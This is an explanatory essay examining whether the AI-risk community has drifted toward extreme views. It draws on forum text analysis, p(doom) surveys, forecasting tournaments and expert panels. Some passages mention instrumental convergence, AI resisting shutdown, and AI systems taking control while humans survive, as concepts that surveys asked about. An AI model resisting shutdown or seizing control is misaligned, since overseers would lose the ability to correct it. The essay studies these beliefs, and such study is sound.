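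The researchers wrote 32 example sentences for each framing and used software to measure which set each of the 884 posts was closer to in meaning. The share of tangible posts rose from 28.5% before ChatGPT's release to 39.5% after it. The researchers also sorted 40 posts by hand, and the software's labels matched their consensus on 34 of them (85%), which is respectable given that any two of the human readers agreed only about 80% of the time. But with so few test posts, the software's true accuracy could easily be anywhere from about 71% to 93%. The researchers think the 11-point rise probably overstates the change, because many posts mix the two framings, but they also found a shift using stricter measures.

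The timing suggests that members were responding to events. A powerful chatbot had just become available, and more posts discussed what people could do with such systems. If members had only been reinforcing the forum's usual framing, abstract posts should have become more common. The researchers didn't compare the same authors before and after, so some of the change may have come from newcomers.

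The study cannot test group polarization about AI risk, because it measured which dangers people wrote about, not how likely they thought those dangers were. Someone who posts about removing safety training might put the chance of human extinction at 1% or at 90%. Forum members could have started writing more about tangible risks while their probability estimates rose, fell or stayed the same.

The researchers also found that up to 94% of forum authors had written posts in both categories, and concluded that the forum hadn't split into ideological camps. Much of that overlap comes from posts that were hard for the software to classify. Among the clearest posts, the overlap fell to 2.3%, partly because few authors had written several clear ones. Even if the overlap is real, it could mean that members debate openly and follow each other's arguments, or that they share an outlook in which both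 kinds of danger lead to catastrophe. To tell these apart, a study would have to record what forum authors concluded and how they treated people who disagreed.

### The dispute over which side to take

Members disagree in public, sometimes fiercely. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark asked LessWrong readers, "Which side of the AI safety community are you in?" One side wanted to race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), but to do it safely. The other wanted to stop the race. One commenter said that people on the first side were taking part in a conflict, not just expressing a view, and compared them to statisticians who denied that smoking causes cancer. Another objected to dividing people into sides and preferred to see "a bunch of confused humans in a complex domain" who could still change their minds. This commenter feared a repeat of American climate politics, where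 public doubt grew even as the evidence got stronger.

The commenters were worried about a split into hostile camps, which is polarization in the everyday sense. Such a split is different from group polarization but could cause it. In Hogg, Turner and Davidson's experiment, groups shifted away from their rivals, so two AI safety camps might push each other further apart.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, who disagreed about what mistakes the movement had made. Some blamed its insularity or its reliance on theoretical arguments, while others thought that campaigning for a pause in AI development had been misguided. But a reader pointed out that many of those interviewed were close to Open Philanthropy. People can also argue about policy while sharing the same view of the risk. Two researchers who both put the chance of catastrophe at 30% might disagree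 about whether to halt development, so an argument about a halt doesn't show that the community's risk estimates vary widely.

Support for stopping AI has become more visible. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a "Stop the AI Race" protest at which the founder of PauseAI's American branch spoke, and suggests that the community raised the alarm before it had built a broad coalition. The change could be drift toward an extreme, but it could also be a correction, since Cremer and Kemp had complained that the field hardly ever considered stopping AI. A researcher who has put the risk at 20% since 2019 might once have worked on technical safety because she thought a halt was politically impossible. If she now thinks governments might agree to one, she could join a protest without having changed her estimate of the risk.

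Group polarization would be the better explanation if support for a halt had grown faster among people who talk mostly to other supporters than among similar people who follow the same news. Nobody seems to have made that comparison, and a correction explains the change at least as well. Counting signatures or protesters won't show which explanation is right, because the counts include both people who have wanted a halt for years and people who have just changed their minds.

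## What surveys and forecasting experiments show about drift

The charge of polarization needs evidence that members' estimates of AI risk rose. Nobody seems to have published a series that puts the same question about AI catastrophe to the same people every few years, either from the LessWrong and EA surveys or from surveys of AI safety researchers. The surveys that do exist asked different people different questions:

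| Year | Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 75 AI safety and governance researchers | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% |
| 2021 | 44 researchers on long-term AI topics | The future loses much of its value because AI systems don't do what their deployers intended | 30% |
| 2023 | 493 people in the LessWrong census | A catastrophe from any cause kills over 90% of humanity before 2100 | 65%, or possibly 35% |
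| 2026 | 59 people at a summit on existential risk | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |

### Have estimates inside the communities risen?

The 2020 and 2021 surveys are the most closely matched, and the median tripled between them. But when the people who ran them compared them in the comments on *Existential risk from AI survey results* (2021), they didn't suggest that researchers had become more worried. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) ran the 2021 survey, and five of the 27 people who named an employer also worked there, compared with one of 43 in 2020. In 2021, the median was 70% among MIRI staff and 26% among people who named other employers.

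That still leaves a gap between 26% and 10%, and the format of the answers may explain some of it. In 2020, respondents chose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and two above 90%, which could have made low answers look normal. In 2021, respondents typed in a number, and some had probably followed the forum argument that led Bensinger to run the survey. With samples this small, who responds and how the form is designed can change the median as much as years of drift might.

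The 2020 *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* also provides rare evidence about individuals changing their minds. In it, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. In this scenario, which Bostrom's book made famous, a single hostile AI system quickly takes over the world. If discussion had simply reinforced the field's original story, most respondents should have raised their estimates.

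However, respondents were estimating how likely this scenario was if AI did cause a catastrophe, so their overall p(doom) may still have risen. For example, if someone's p(doom) rose from 10% to 30% while the share she gave this scenario fell from half to a sixth, she would have lowered her answer to this question despite tripling her p(doom). Respondents were also relying on memory.

The LessWrong census is hard to use as evidence of drift because its question about catastrophe was confusingly worded, although volunteers have run the census on and off since 2009. In 2023 the question's heading referred to catastrophe, but its text was about reaching 2100 without one, so the median answer of 65% could mean the chance of catastrophe or the chance of avoiding it. In 2024 the organiser asked for the chance that humanity would not reach 2100 without such a catastrophe, and a reader asked for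 wording that avoided both negations. Neither year's question was specifically about AI.

A LessWrong census question about the date of the "singularity", roughly the point when AI transforms the world, did show a large change. The median answer in 2022 was earlier than three-quarters of the answers in 2016, and by 2023 the median was 2040. But 3,083 people answered the census in 2016 and only 186 in 2022, and about 65% of those who answered in 2023 said they had never taken it before. Machine learning researchers outside the community also changed their forecasts. Their median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Both groups had seen the same rapid progress in AI, so group polarization isn't needed to explain the change on LessWrong.

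The 2026 figure comes from leaders and thinkers at an invitation-only summit, and covers only those who agreed to publish their answers. One forum commenter complained of an "echo chambre" effect. He said the organisers had invited people who broadly agreed, recommended memos by some of the most central among them, and then reported the attendees' priorities as the view of the field's leaders. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had decided which memos became prominent, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading them. This argument was mainly about priorities, not p(doom), but it shows how hard it is to survey a community's leaders without also choosing which views to include.

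Members' estimates vary widely. A March post on Astral Codex Ten (2023), a blog popular with rationalists, listed estimates from people who were all concerned about AI, ranging from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and 3% for MacAskill to over 90% for Yudkowsky. At the 2026 summit, answers ranged from 5% to 95%. A group can share assumptions and still disagree about a number, but if discussion had pulled everyone toward the same high estimate, the range should be narrower.

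### What other AI researchers think

The best repeated question was put to people outside the communities. AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, asked authors from leading machine learning conferences to divide their probability among five outcomes of advanced AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but some of the answers behind it changed. Grace (2023) compared the first two surveys in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* and noted a "new big black bar of doom" on the chart, made up of people who thought extremely bad outcomes very likely. Some researchers outside the AI risk communities have therefore become very worried too.

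These numbers also depend on how the questions were worded. According to Grace's *FAQ*, differently worded questions about extinction in 2023 had medians of 5% or 10%. Only about 15% of the people invited that year took part, and a commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey. If so, the true median would be lower than 5%, and the gap between the communities and everyone else would be wider than it looks.

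Some gap would exist even without social influence, because people who already think the danger is high are more likely to take up AI safety research.

Newer expert panels still assign fairly low probabilities to the most extreme outcomes. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI experts, superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's answers from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and a 10% chance if it is rapid.

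An overall estimate would depend on the probability of rapid progress, which is hard to get from the panel's answers. The panel's first report gave it as 23%. A reader objected in the comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) that the experts had predicted what share of the panel would later say that progress had been rapid, and had not been asked how likely it was. The institute corrected the report.

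A 10% chance of mass death is far above what most people would call negligible, and these experts aren't all members of the AI risk communities. The panel's superforecasters were more worried than its experts about smaller disasters. Their median estimate of the chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage was 70%, against 62% for the experts and 35% for the public. Such concern among professional sceptics suggests that concern about AI isn't mainly a product of these communities.

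### Does knowing the arguments make people worry?

One defence of the communities is that outsiders are less worried because they don't know the arguments. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two clusters of opinion. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI. People in the other expected advanced AI to act more like an agent, with drives such as self-preservation.

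The least worried experts were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Among experts who knew about "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people, 15% thought we could always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. Across the whole sample, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that gaining resources and avoiding shutdown would be useful to AI systems with very different goals.

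Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. This is plausible, since someone who has never heard why an AI might resist shutdown has less reason to doubt that it could be switched off. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, which would produce the same pattern. The concepts are also partly the communities' own vocabulary. One of the four, "coherent extrapolated volition", is Yudkowsky's name for what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. People who know the term may have spent time around rationalists, so a critic could say that the survey shows the rationalists' influence.

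An experiment within the survey could have helped separate these explanations. Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four short texts, including a warning from the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Participants became slightly more worried afterwards, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. This is some evidence against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments, although a few minutes of reading can't replace years of familiarity with them.

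The correlations were also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which explains only about 5% of the variation in that belief. About 10% of those invited took part, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

### What happens when worried people argue with sceptics

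If members' estimates are high because they rarely hear good objections, contact with well-informed opponents should lower those estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute has run two experiments that bear on this.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute says the four-stage process offered money for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants' forecasts converged very little over the months of argument. By the end, the median expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The institute's *Forecasting Existential Risks* presents the full results.

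The tournament covered many subjects, so in April and May 2023 the institute ran a follow-up on AI alone. It was an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The organisers found eleven concerned experts through Open Philanthropy staff and the wider EA community. These experts argued with eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. After eight weeks, neither group had moved much toward the other. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

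This result counts against the simplest version of the charge, that members would become less worried if they met some sceptics. But the experiment was small, and the organisers had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so easily persuaded people were unlikely to be included. The concerned participants also spent less time on it, a median of 31 hours compared with the sceptics' 80. And if years in a like-minded community had shaped how someone thought about AI, an eight-week experiment might not be long enough to undo that influence.

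The organisers thought the disagreement came mostly from different expectations about the long run and from deeper differences in worldview, such as how far to trust a theoretical argument about something that has never happened. Such differences can sustain disagreement even when both sides listen and reason well. For example, if both groups accepted new evidence that doubled the odds of catastrophe, the sceptics' estimate would rise from 0.12% to about 0.24% and the concerned group's from 20% to 33%, widening the gap between them from about 20 percentage points to 33.

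The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might narrow their disagreement. One of the best they found was expected to narrow it by only about one percentage point. However, they disagreed far less when the organisers asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave a 40% chance. The sceptics therefore took the danger seriously, but mostly doubted that it would arrive so soon or be so final.

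The definition of existential catastrophe was also strict. Josh Rosenberg of the institute explained on the EA Forum that it meant extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". One test for a collapse was a world economy of less than $1 trillion a year, about a hundredth of its size in 2022. The definition might not cover a world in which AI systems took control while people survived and the economy boomed, although many at the 2026 summit would presumably have called that permanent disempowerment.

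*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyze the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. It also found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagreed mainly about forecasts and about cause and effect, and rarely about current facts. For example, they differed over how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. More contact between the groups may not settle questions like these, though new evidence might.

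### Whose forecasts came true

Some of that evidence has arrived. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares them with the 2022 forecasts. Four were about AI milestones. The table shows how likely each group had thought the result that actually occurred:

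| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. The experts, who gave higher estimates of extinction risk, were closer to the truth on these questions. This bears on the charge that people worried about AI have lost touch with reality, since critics often say they expect too much of the technology. The experts gave the olympiad result nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did. But all four results came from the same burst of progress, so treating them as independent would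 again count one piece of evidence several times.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat simple rules such as assuming that current trends would continue. Experts were more overoptimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the real price was $7.50. Perhaps experts tend to expect fast progress in the technologies they study, and happened to be right about AI.

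Later forecasts of AI have been closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two others, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. In 2025 experts still expected slower progress than the heads of AI companies did. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of those leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

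But forecasting what AI can do is only part of estimating p(doom). Suppose a sceptic thinks AI has a 50% chance of far surpassing people this century, and a 0.8% chance of causing extinction if it does. Her p(doom) is 0.4%. If new results convince her that such AI is certain to arrive, her p(doom) only doubles to 0.8%, still well below the experts' 3%. The rest of the disagreement is about whether people could control such a system, and benchmark scores provide little evidence about that.

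The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom says by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

Nobody can score p(doom) in the same way. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to check the forecasts. If it survives to 2100, someone who forecast a 20% chance of catastrophe can point out that they thought survival was four times as likely. The sceptics put the chance at 0.12% and the concerned group at 20%, so survival is only about 1.25 times as likely on the sceptics' forecast. Even seventy more years without a catastrophe would therefore do little to show which group was right.
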